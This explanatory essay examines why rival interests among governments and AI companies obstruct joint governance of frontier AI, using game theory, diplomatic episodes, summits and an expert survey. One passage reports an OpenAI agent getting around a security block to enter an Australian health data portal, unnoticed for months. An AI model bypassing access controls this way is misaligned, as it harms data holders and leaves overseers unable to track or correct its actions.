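# Why conflicting interests among governments and companies hinder collective governance of advanced AI

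## Who has to agree, on what, and why agreement is hard

Collective governance of AI means rules or commitments on AI that several governments, companies or both adopt together and expect each other to keep. The debate about it centres on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and those about to surpass them) and on superintelligence, AI that would greatly exceed human performance in nearly all fields. Governments and developers hope for large gains from such systems in medicine, science, industry and military strength. They also run risks that cross borders. Criminals or hostile states could misuse the systems, and people could lose control of them, which means that nobody could any longer correct or stop an AI system acting against human interests. A loss of control would threaten the developer and its rival alike, as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026)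 point out in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*

Nearly everyone involved therefore has some reason to want common rules. But the parties want different things from AI, some would lose more than others if its development slowed, and each may benefit, at least for a while, from pressing ahead while the others hold back.

### The parties and what each wants

The US government wants American companies to stay ahead, above all of Chinese ones. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, says successive administrations have restricted exports and investment partly to help industry at home and partly to keep critical technology from rivals. Chatham House, a British policy institute, describes the goal as artificial general intelligence (AI that can stand in for human thinking on most tasks) or superintelligence,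 which would give the winner an advantage no rival could match. The hope of winning makes strict domestic regulation unattractive, and the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 sought to shield the industry from it.

China's government wants to close the gap with the US and avoid being vulnerable to a superior American system. Chatham House puts expected Chinese AI investment for 2025 at $98 billion, up 48 per cent, against a reported $110 billion of private investment in the US. The two figures may not cover the same kinds of investment, but together the two countries outspend the rest of the world. Beijing also wants to keep its own companies in check, which has been costly before. According to Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, it broke up large technology companies, including Alibaba, between 2020 and 2023, while their shares lost trillions of dollars in value.

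The European Union and other middle powers (wealthy, influential states without a frontier AI industry on the American or Chinese scale) could be harmed by an accident abroad, caused by an AI system they had little say over. They want protection and a voice, but they also want an AI industry and fear that strict rules will send investment elsewhere. In 2024 the EU adopted the AI Act, the first comprehensive AI law, and it also has an industrial policy for AI. Smaller states mostly have to accept rules set in larger markets.

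Developing countries often have more immediate concerns, since some still lack the basic infrastructure to use AI. Their governments want access to it for purposes such as reducing poverty. They have reason to be wary of safety rules written by a few rich states, because such rules could raise the cost of entry and preserve the current leaders' advantage. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues count fairness in development among the key challenges for cooperation.

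Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, want revenue, investment and to lead the field. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and adopted a "capped-profit" structure just over three years later so that it could spend more on computing power and talent. Managers may favour stronger safeguards but still fear falling behind faster competitors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes this pressure for institutions in general. Some of the largest companies ask governments for regulation, but Just Security attributes this at least partly to the hope that favourable rules will raise their competitors' costs.

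Chip and cloud companies sell the computing power that frontier developers depend on. They presumably want to sell more of it, in as many countries as possible, so a limit on AI training or a ban on exports would reduce their sales. They also matter to governance because inspectors can count chips and visit data centres, while software is much harder to inspect.

The article in Just Security calls the situation a tragedy because the more leverage a party has over AI, the less interest it has in regulating it. The article was written when the AI Act was still a draft, and the EU has since shown that a party with a large market can legislate. But the description still fits the two governments with authority over the leading developers, which also have the most to lose by slowing them down. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) gives a related reason from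 the theory of international political economy: states often have an incentive to rely on powerful corporations rather than constrain them.

### What they would have to settle

A joint solution needs four things, and each leans on the ones before it.

1. A shared account of the problem: what could go wrong, how likely it is, and which systems could cause it. A party that would lose by the remedy has a motive to dispute the diagnosis.
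2. A division of the costs, which include lost revenue, a smaller lead and later benefits. Each party gains by arguing that the others should give up more.
3. A way to check compliance. Inspectors who see enough to confirm that a rival is keeping its word may also see secrets on which the rival's security or business depends.
4. A response to breaches, known to everyone beforehand. Punishing a cheat is costly for those who trade with it or fear it, so each party would rather leave the punishing to others.

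Supporters of technical monitoring sometimes start with the third item. Writing about nuclear weapons, Allan Krass argued that verification can only be a tool for a process that rests on a shared recognition of the danger. Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply his point to superintelligence in *The Manhattan Trap*.

Calls for AI governance can also easily leave out how the costs would be divided. A critic in Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* faults an open letter, whose signatories include executives and co-founders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, for requesting guardrails without saying who pays for them.

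The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out most ozone-destroying chemicals, handled the first two items unusually well. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) link its success to clear scientific agreement on the danger, the existence of substitutes, and transfers of money and technology that made joining attractive to developing countries. They expect AI to be harder because it moves faster, involves more kinds of actor and affects competition more directly. Substitutes are also a problem, because a state that gives up the most capable AI system has nothing equally capable to replace it, whereas a refrigerator maker could switch to another gas.

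The parties could have different laws, but they would need to address gaps between those laws that could let dangerous development move from one country to another.

### Why a common danger is not enough

Social scientists use the term "collective action problem" for a situation in which each party, acting on its own interest, helps produce a result that all of them like less than one they could reach together. AI development can take this form when each developer speeds up to gain the advantages of being first, and together they raise the risk of a catastrophe for everyone. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* also covers parties who misjudge their interests, so that each would do best by cooperating but believes the opposite. Governments could well be misjudging the value of a lead in AI in this way, since nobody has yet won such a race and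 seen the results.

Agreement is hard partly because the harm from AI can fall on people other than its developers. This is an externality, a harm or benefit to others that the actor leaves out of the decision. In 2022 and 2023, before robust countermeasures existed, developers made language models widely available that could write malware. The victims of an attack would bear most of the damage, not the developer. Drug companies also compete hard, but Grey and Segerie observe that they rarely race to cut safety testing, because official approval, liability and insurance make the company bear the consequences of failure. In 2025, Grey and Segerie found few such pressures on AI developers.

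Safety measures benefit others besides those who take them. Some are public goods, meaning that nobody can keep others from using them and one party's use does not diminish them. A stable climate is a public good, and so is a published technique for examining what happens inside an AI model, because every developer can apply it. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods, since the company that does the safety work pays the full cost but receives only part of the benefit. Blomquist and colleagues add that some safety work also makes systems more capable, so a government may withhold knowledge that would make AI safer for everyone.

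Free riding means enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it. A state free rides if it benefits from the safety created when others restrict dangerous AI capabilities but continues its own development. Its officials can reason that the state will be safer if others hold back, even if it does not, and that its own restraint will not protect it if others press ahead.

This reasoning is weaker in small groups. David Hume noted that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, while a thousand people will each look for an excuse not to help. Few states and companies can build frontier AI, so governing it is closer to the two-neighbour case than addressing climate change is. A very powerful state may even gain enough from some safety measures to adopt them on its own. The number of developers can grow, though,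 and UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports on a model in which each additional firm makes the race riskier.

### Two kinds of dilemma

Some collective action problems are much easier than others. In *Collective action on artificial intelligence*, De Neufville and Baum (2021) distinguish situations by whether acting in the collective interest also serves the individual. Developers' interests mostly align when they are settling on a common technical platform, because each gains from compatibility. Their interests diverge in a competitive race, where one party can gain at the others' expense. In his own summary of the paper, De Neufville (2021) says that a race could bring useful systems sooner, but is dangerous when the wish to win conflicts with the general interest in safety.

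Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, makes it possible to say exactly how far interests diverge. Suppose that two states each choose between restraint and racing, which here means developing AI as fast as possible for fear of falling behind, at some cost in safety. Neither knows what the other will choose. The first number in each cell is State A's payoff, the second is State B's, and higher is better. The numbers are only illustrative. This is a prisoner's dilemma:

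| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. The game is called the prisoner's dilemma, after a story by the mathematician Albert Tucker. Two colleagues had already tried the game in an experiment in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*.

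Now let racing alone be worth 2 instead of 4, perhaps because the winner would have to live with a system that it built too hastily to control. Everything else stays the same. The result is a trust dilemma, which game theorists also call a stag hunt or an assurance game:

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A still does better by racing if B races (1 against 0), but it now does better by restraining itself if B does the same (3 against 2). Both sides racing and both sides holding back are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side gains by changing its choice alone. A's best choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to restrain itself. Call this probability *p*.

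- Restraint gives A an expected payoff of 3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 3*p*.
- Racing gives A 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*.
- Restraint is better when 3*p* > 1 + *p*, that is, when *p* > ½.

At *p* = 0.6, the expected value of restraint is 1.8 and that of racing is 1.6. At *p* = 0.4, the values are 1.2 and 1.4, so A should race even though it would much rather that both held back. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives 3*p* for restraint and 1 + 3*p* for racing, so racing is better by exactly 1 however much A trusts B. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019), a study of cooperation among artificial agents, distinguishes the two games by motive, with players defecting out of fear in a stag hunt and out of both fear and greed in a prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance can remove the fear but not the greed.

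The threshold of one half is specific to these payoffs. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state needs less confidence as mutual restraint becomes more valuable relative to mutual racing. The table supports this, since any *p* above 0.2 is enough if mutual restraint is worth 6. The threshold also depends on how badly a state fares when it holds back alone. If that payoff is −3 instead of 0, with the rest of the trust dilemma unchanged, *p* has to exceed 0.8.

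Both tables assume that each state cares only about its own number. Such a state is concerned with absolute gains, or how much better off a deal makes it. Relative gains are how much better off the deal makes it compared with a rival. If a deal is worth 5 to the US and 3 to China, both gain absolutely, but China loses ground relative to the US. Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* describes two schools of thought divided over which kind of gain states care about. Neoliberal institutionalists assume that states care mainly about absolute gains and stress the prospects for cooperation, while structural realists assume that states care largely about relative gains and stress the prospects for conflict. According to The Open University's *China and the USA*, many realists take the milder view that relative gains matter most to a state facing a powerful and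 antagonistic rival.

Even a moderate concern of this sort changes the trust dilemma. If each state subtracts a fraction *w* of the other's payoff from its own, and *w* is 0.2, the value of mutual restraint drops from 3 to 2.4. Racing alone stays at 2 because the other side gets nothing. Restraint now makes sense for A only if *p* is above 0.75. Once *w* passes one third, racing alone is worth more than mutual restraint, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

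Duncan Snidal argued in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two rivals but matters much less when there are more than two, or when the game is not a prisoner's dilemma. In a later exchange (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Joseph Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist case, and Snidal replied with a further proof that the effect shrinks as the number of states grows. His result is only modestly reassuring about AI because it depends on having more competitors, and most of the states that could join an AI agreement do not compete at the frontier, where the contest is still largely between the US and China.

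## Why the parties do not agree on what the problem is

The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma above differ only in the value of racing alone, which a government can only guess. Suppose that racing alone is worth 4 if the winner keeps control of its system and −6 if it does not. If the chance of losing control is *q*, the expected value of racing alone is 4(1 − *q*) − 6*q*, or 4 − 10*q*. With the other values unchanged, this falls below 3, the value of mutual restraint, when *q* exceeds 10 per cent. A government that puts the chance at 5 per cent is therefore in a prisoner's dilemma (3.5 against 3), while one that puts it at 20 per cent is in a trust dilemma (2 against 3). Two governments with identical interests could disagree about whether a deal is worth having just because they estimate the danger differently.

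Real governments disagree about more than the size of *q*. Many would not rank loss of control as their top concern.

### Seven problems and who would pay to solve them

The table lists seven descriptions of the problem. The last column is inferred from each remedy, because advocates seldom say who would bear the burden.

| Problem | Who stresses it | Usual remedy | Who would bear much of the cost |
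|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Many safety researchers, some heads of US AI companies | Slower frontier development | Leading developers, and China if chip controls come with it |
| Misuse by criminals | Security officials, developers of closed models | Limits on who can obtain capable models | Developers of open models, many of them Chinese |
| Military use and espionage | China's security ministry, about US models | Restraint abroad, more state control at home | US developers, Chinese internet users |
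| Unequal access | Developing countries, with Chinese support | Transfers of technology and computing power | Rich states and technology owners |
| Lost jobs | Workers and voters | Slower adoption, compensation | Employers and taxpayers |
| Concentrated corporate power | European regulators, some Chinese scholars | Disclosure, competition law | The largest US companies |
| Losing to a rival | US officials | Export controls, light regulation at home | China, and whoever an accident harms |

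Most of these descriptions place the burden of solving the problem on somebody else, though there are exceptions. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow the improvement of its models, which would presumably cost his own company revenue. But he has also backed limits on chip exports and other measures to widen the American lead over China, according to Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’*. The Chinese Foreign Ministry replied that "threat narratives" make cooperation on AI regulation harder. *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, attributed his position to commercial interests.

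China's own definition of the problem is easy to trace to its interests. In the same month, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article listing six major AI risks. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen began with threats to "political security, institutional security, and ideological security", such as fabricated rumours that hostile forces can now spread cheaply. He also named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a leap in hacking capability, though he did not allege that anyone had used them against China. Antena 3's *„Amenință direct securitatea noastră”. Agenția de spionaj a Chinei avertizează despre riscurile*, drawing on the Financial Times, points out that he did not warn of human extinction or ask Chinese companies to slow down.

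Chen's ministry exists to protect the Party's rule, and his remedies would give it more power. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore quoted in Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), thinks Chen's article shows that Beijing treats AI safety as a rivalry rather than a shared humanitarian task. He is probably right, but the fear could still be sincere. American models had become much better at hacking, and diplomats and academics told the Financial Times that this had made Beijing more worried about its weaknesses.

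American officials often define the problem as the possibility that China wins. After a White House lunch with technology executives on 29 September 2026, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said everyone had agreed that American leadership in AI was the most important thing for national security. Amodei said at the same event that "we can win safely". The Tribune's *Inaugurating the era of Super Intelligence* quotes both. If the problem is losing to China, limiting American development makes it worse, even if the limit improves safety.

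Developing countries have the least influence over which problem comes first. Federica Marconi, a researcher at Italy's Institute of International Affairs, argues in CIVICUS's *Powerful states view AI governance as a tool* that major powers use AI governance to improve their strategic and economic position, and that the countries of the global south remain underrepresented. Unequal access is a real grievance for these countries, and it is also useful to Beijing. The Asia Times reports that Beijing formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly from the global south, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026.

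Conflicting interests explain only part of the disagreement, because people who are not defending a country's interests disagree too. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) found little consensus, even among scholars, about which AI problems should come first. Some scholars focus on possible threats to human existence, while others would put other problems first. AI also raises several different problems at once. An official who worries about autonomous weapons and one who worries about biased hiring software may both be right, but they have little to offer each other in a negotiation.

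### Geneva, May 2024

Interest and belief are hardest to separate in the first official talks on AI between the US and China. A meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in Woodside, California, in November 2023 led to the talks. The Los Angeles Times reported that Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel for AI, and that the large American delegation went to the talks in Switzerland in May 2024 with high hopes.

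Four people who attended told the newspaper that those hopes ended when the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic, almost theoretical, and quickly turned to export controls, the American restrictions on selling advanced chips and related technology to China. The delegates regarded these controls as one more attempt to hold their country back. A Chinese state television report, CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), mentions only that the two sides discussed technological risks and global governance.

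Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later said that Chinese officials naturally see any American initiative to limit a capability "as being a trap". They had some grounds for this, because Washington had introduced its chip controls to hinder Chinese AI development, and those controls were already in place when the Americans came to discuss other limits. Roberts and colleagues note that a Chinese delegate had complained at the UN Security Council in July 2023 that export controls undermined the prospects for cooperation, so the delegates in Geneva were repeating a known position. A general limit on frontier development would also have preserved the US lead.

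Sullivan also has another explanation. Chinese officials were less convinced than Americans that artificial general intelligence was coming, and Chinese policy concentrated on using AI in factories, robots and services. Loss of control seemed abstract to them because it had little to do with the AI they planned to use. If this explanation is right, they changed the subject because they didn't believe in the danger, and would have done so even without export controls.

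Not everyone accepts that China lacks interest in general intelligence. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, says China fell behind because it lacked computing power, not by choice. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says many Americans find China's stated focus on applications hard to believe and wonder whether it has a secret programme. Suspicion and disbelief, the two explanations of what happened at Geneva, would have led to the same conduct. Only an offer to relax the chip controls in exchange for talks on runaway AI could have shown which explanation was right, and there is no report that the Americans made one.

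American and Chinese officials each fear that the other side is setting a trap. In hindsight, officials in Washington believe that China's entry to the World Trade Organization and the cybersecurity negotiations under Barack Obama left American companies worse off. Some now expect Beijing to ask for concessions on the grounds that it is behind in AI.

### A dispute about words

By September 2026 the US and Chinese governments no longer used the same name for the technology. Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the US should replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. He met Xi Jinping in Washington later that week. Afterwards the White House said the two leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and Trump wrote that Xi had seemed to like it.

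Beijing responded politely to Trump's switch from "AI" to "super intelligence" but conceded nothing. In Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), a Foreign Ministry spokesperson says China attaches importance to the American position and respects "their choice of the term". The ministry neither confirmed nor denied Trump's account of the conversation, according to The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*.

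On 29 September Trump made the change official with an order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in their correspondence, reports and websites. For now, the term covers exactly the technologies that the law calls artificial intelligence. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that Trump's science adviser has 60 days to propose a new legal definition.

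Trump's stated reason for the new name is that the old one no longer fits today's systems. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* describes the aim as improving AI's reputation with a public that blames it for high electricity prices and lost jobs. In a Quinnipiac University poll the newspaper cites, 71 per cent of respondents wanted stricter guardrails and 73 per cent would oppose a new data centre in their community.

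The renaming matters for governance because "superintelligence" already meant something else. Jean-Pierre Dubé, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, objects in TechCentral.ie's *Trump signs executive order banning the term 'AI' in favour of 'SI'* that people in technology use the word in the much narrower sense given earlier. An American official who proposes rules for "super intelligence" may now be talking about an ordinary chatbot. In official American vocabulary, a researcher who wants governments to prohibit superintelligence in the older sense appears to want a ban on AI.

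Governments can tolerate much of this disagreement. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Zongyuan Zoe Liu compares what each government published after Trump's visit to China in May 2026. Both claimed to have agreed on "strategic stability" but meant different things by it, which she calls a mutually useful ambiguity. Such a phrase helps two leaders end a visit well, but it is much less help to an engineer who has to decide whether the other country should hear about an incident.

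Liu Chong, a researcher at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), wants to start with that engineer's question. CICIR is a think tank with links to Chen's security ministry. His proposal became public days after the Washington summit, and 최, in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, summarises it for the South Korean news agency Newspim. Liu Chong thinks the technology moves too fast for fixed red lines. He would have governments, companies and researchers first agree on terms, for instance:

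- how much independent action by an AI system counts as dangerous autonomy
- which kinds of model behaviour count as a security incident
- at what point growing risk means that a developer should slow or stop training

The two countries would not need the same industrial policy, and neither would have to hand over its core technology or model parameters (the numbers that make up a trained model). They could compete even more fiercely than now, as long as they maintained a minimum of risk management.

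This text is more promising than Chen's article, mainly because of the third question. But it isn't neutral. Liu Chong also wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks, since most of their best models are closed to outsiders, and he wants mature safety technology to become a public good. Both requests would have the Americans give something to others. Liu is also a scholar, and his government has not adopted his suggestion.

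### Four summits, four titles

Britain began a series of international AI summits in 2023. Governments could have used them to work out a common definition of the problem, but each host has chosen a new subject.

Britain called its November 2023 meeting at Bletchley Park the AI Safety Summit and concentrated on the misuse and loss of control of frontier systems. Twenty-eight countries, including the US and China, and the EU signed a declaration recognising the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, a week after the Geneva talks, South Korea kept safety on the agenda and added innovation and inclusivity. Sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, made voluntary safety commitments. China's government, which had signed at Bletchley, did not sign the ministers' statement in Seoul.

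Investment, jobs, the environment and wider access took up much of the agenda at the AI Action Summit, which France held in Paris in February 2025. About sixty signatories, including China, supported a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the US and Britain refused to sign. Vice-President JD Vance warned the meeting that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address national security enough. Because the two governments had different objections, revising the statement to satisfy one might not have won over both.

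India called its February 2026 summit in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit and focused it on development and access. More than eighty countries, this time including both the US and China, endorsed the declaration, which relied on voluntary measures. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the summit that the US rejected global governance of AI.

More countries signed as the subject broadened from catastrophic risk to nearly everything that AI might affect. This is partly because later hosts invited more countries, which is fairer, but a text is also easier to sign when it lets every government keep its own definition. The members of the G20, a group of large economies, all support fairness in AI, and the EU and China can both say they are keeping that principle while treating facial recognition differently. According to Roberts and colleagues, the EU's approach involves a ban, while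 China, in the name of social stability, permits systems that recognise ethnicity.

### Where experts disagree

If national interest fully explained the disagreement, experts answering anonymously ought to agree much more than diplomats do. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see each other's answers and reasons before revising their own. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, held between September and November 2025.

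The experts considered 24 risks over the five years to 2030, rating severity only where they had relevant knowledge. For each risk they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on a similar scale to things like democracy. They did this once for business as usual and once on the assumption that governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. These five came out as the most severe:

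| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5 to 10% |

The order means very little, since only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth. Opinion was just as scattered when Saeri and colleagues asked the experts to pick the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 per cent, while random picking would have given each risk 12.5 per cent. Some risks also ranked very differently on the two measures. Overreliance on AI was eighth among the experts' worries and twentieth in severity.

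"Competitive dynamics", the study's term for racing by developers or states, tied for first in severity. Its estimated chance of catastrophe fell by more than half in the scenario where governments and companies make pragmatic efforts. Saeri and colleagues warn that they cannot tell whether large drops reflect problems that are easy to treat or just high starting estimates. Competition is also the main reason to doubt that governments and companies will make those efforts.

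The list of 24 risks that the experts rated includes the AI race itself but not losing it to a rival, which is the danger American officials put first.

They also thought that AI users and the public were the most vulnerable, while governments and developers of general-purpose AI had the greatest responsibility to act. Saeri and colleagues observe that more data could settle many disagreements about vulnerability, but that disagreements about responsibility are mostly about values. A government can't learn from more research whether a chip supplier should answer for what its customers build.

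The sample limits what one can conclude about diplomacy. Seventy-nine per cent of the experts came from Europe or North America, so the study cannot show whether Chinese experts would rank the risks differently. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than their colleagues, and specialists in a danger do not necessarily forecast it well. A loss of $100 billion is also far less severe than human extinction. But opinion varied even within this largely Western group, which suggests that honest uncertainty would leave governments in some disagreement even if they had no interests to protect.

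### Who holds the evidence

Better evidence could narrow the factual part of the disagreement, but companies hold most of that evidence. In the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) point out that private companies run most technical evaluations of AI models and that few outsiders can check them. Companies have commercial reasons not to disclose what their systems can do, and security reasons not to disclose the systems' weaknesses. Regulators mostly lack the staff, computing power and legal authority to find out for themselves. When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it promised £100 million over two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues estimate is less than the major companies spend in a week.

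In June 2026 an OpenAI agent collecting Australian medical data got around a security block and entered the data portal of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. CCTV News reports that OpenAI noticed only during a review in August and told the Australians by email on 10 September, nearly three months after the event. CCTV is Chinese state television and has reason to dwell on an American failure, although OpenAI did apologise publicly. The reported dates suggest two separate problems. For perhaps two months OpenAI did not know what its agent had done, so a duty to report would not have helped. It then knew for some weeks before it told Australia.

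Wilkinson and colleagues also argue, more broadly, that international agreements cannot proceed without a shared basic assessment of risk. Trust in the media, governments and scientific institutions has fallen across democracies. People get their information from different sources, and increasingly so do governments. When the parties cannot agree on what counts as credible evidence, or who may judge it, they cannot agree that a risk is serious or that somebody has broken a rule.

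The argument is convincing about company data and less so about the general decline of trust. American and Soviet officials shared almost no sources of information, yet they negotiated arms treaties, helped by satellites that let each side count the other's missiles. Satellites cannot show what an AI model is capable of, so the companies' control of the evidence seems the more serious obstacle.

### Starting without a shared definition

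Governments may be able to start cooperating before they agree on what the problem is. In November 2024, six months after the Geneva talks, Biden and Xi agreed in Peru that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan called it "a breaking of the seal". China did not have to accept the American view of runaway AI, because anyone would consider a machine that launches missiles dangerous. Similarly, Moscow and Washington opened a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, without first agreeing on who was to blame for the crisis.

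Both steps required little sacrifice, however. Neither Washington nor Beijing is known to have been planning to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and a hotline takes no capability away from anyone.

The channel for AI incidents that the US and China agreed to set up in September 2026 will be a better test. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need a threshold for reporting incidents to each other. He suggests one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down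 a hospital.

Suppose an American AI agent enters a Chinese health database, much as OpenAI's did in Australia, and leaves without doing damage. Triolo's trigger would require a call to Beijing, but Chan's probably would not. The officials can open the channel while they disagree about this, but they can't use it reliably until they settle at least that part of the definition.

So cooperation can start early on dangers that both sides already fear, but the lack of a shared definition comes up again in a series of smaller questions. Both sides can answer some of these, such as what counts as an incident, without giving up much. Answering Liu Chong's question about when to slow or stop training would require a much larger sacrifice, because the answer determines how much of its lead, or of its chance to catch up, each side gives up. Governments that estimate the danger differently have no common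 way to judge whether that sacrifice is worthwhile.

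## The case that rivalry makes restraint irrational for a state

A government can believe that advanced AI might escape human control and still conclude that it should develop it as fast as possible. Slowing down on its own would make its systems safer, but it might also let a hostile state reach superintelligence first. People who hold this view usually reason as follows:

1. The first state to build AI far superior to everyone else's may gain a military and economic advantage that nobody can reverse.
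2. A state that pauses cannot be sure that its rival has paused too.
3. Living under a rival's superintelligence may be worse than running the risks of a race.
4. Each state therefore races, even if both governments fear the result.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, used its *2024 Report to Congress* to recommend a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. MeriTalk reported that this topped the list of 32 recommendations. Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), which covered an interview with two of the commissioners about the proposal, described a broad appetite in both parties to outcompete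 China.

Donald Trump gave the shortest version of this case in September 2026, when he wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes him before arguing against such a race. Trump's slogan covers what the winner gains but not the danger. Aschenbrenner's version is the better one to test because he takes the danger seriously and still wants to race.

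### What the first state might gain

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade by providing billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best humans. He compares the effect in battle to the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the US-led coalition had no clear advantage in troops, tanks or artillery. The ground war took 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided munitions, sensors and early stealth aircraft. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because research would move so much faster.

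Nuclear weapons normally protect a weaker state from this kind of defeat, but Aschenbrenner expects them to fail too. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile that got through. He also thinks the leader's economy might grow by tens of per cent a year. At 30 per cent, an economy becomes nearly fourteen times as large in ten years, compared with about a third larger at 3 per cent. If AI systems sped up the development of their own successors, even a few months' lead might be decisive.

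Aschenbrenner fears second place mainly for political reasons. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might turn against them. A robotic army that obeyed one leader perfectly would remove that risk, so a dictatorship with superintelligence might never end. Aschenbrenner says he does not know what China's leaders intend and allows that they might behave responsibly, but he doesn't want to depend on it. Officials in Beijing could reason the same way about a permanent American advantage, so by this argument both sides will race.

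The argument also requires China to be a serious competitor. Many Americans doubted this in 2024, when Chinese models at best matched those of second-tier US companies. Aschenbrenner replied that China could already make good enough chips, had built about as much new electricity capacity in a decade as the US had in total, and could steal the algorithms it lacked.

### Why neither side can rely on a pause

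Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful" because he thinks a state could gain too much by cheating. In the 1980s the US and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their nuclear arsenals but kept thousands of warheads each. If one had secretly built more, the other could still have retaliated, so cheating would have gained very little. A world with no nuclear weapons would be much less stable, because the first state to build a few could threaten everyone else. He thinks an AI pause would be similarly unstable. If a few months' lead is decisive, a state could start a secret crash programme and win before the others could respond.

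Aschenbrenner does want an agreement eventually. Once it was clear that the US would win, it could promise China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits if China accepted limits on dangerous technology. But China would first have to endure the period in which it was losing. Aschenbrenner himself expects tremendous incentives to strike first during that period, because the state that is behind would have only a short time to disable its rival's computing centres.

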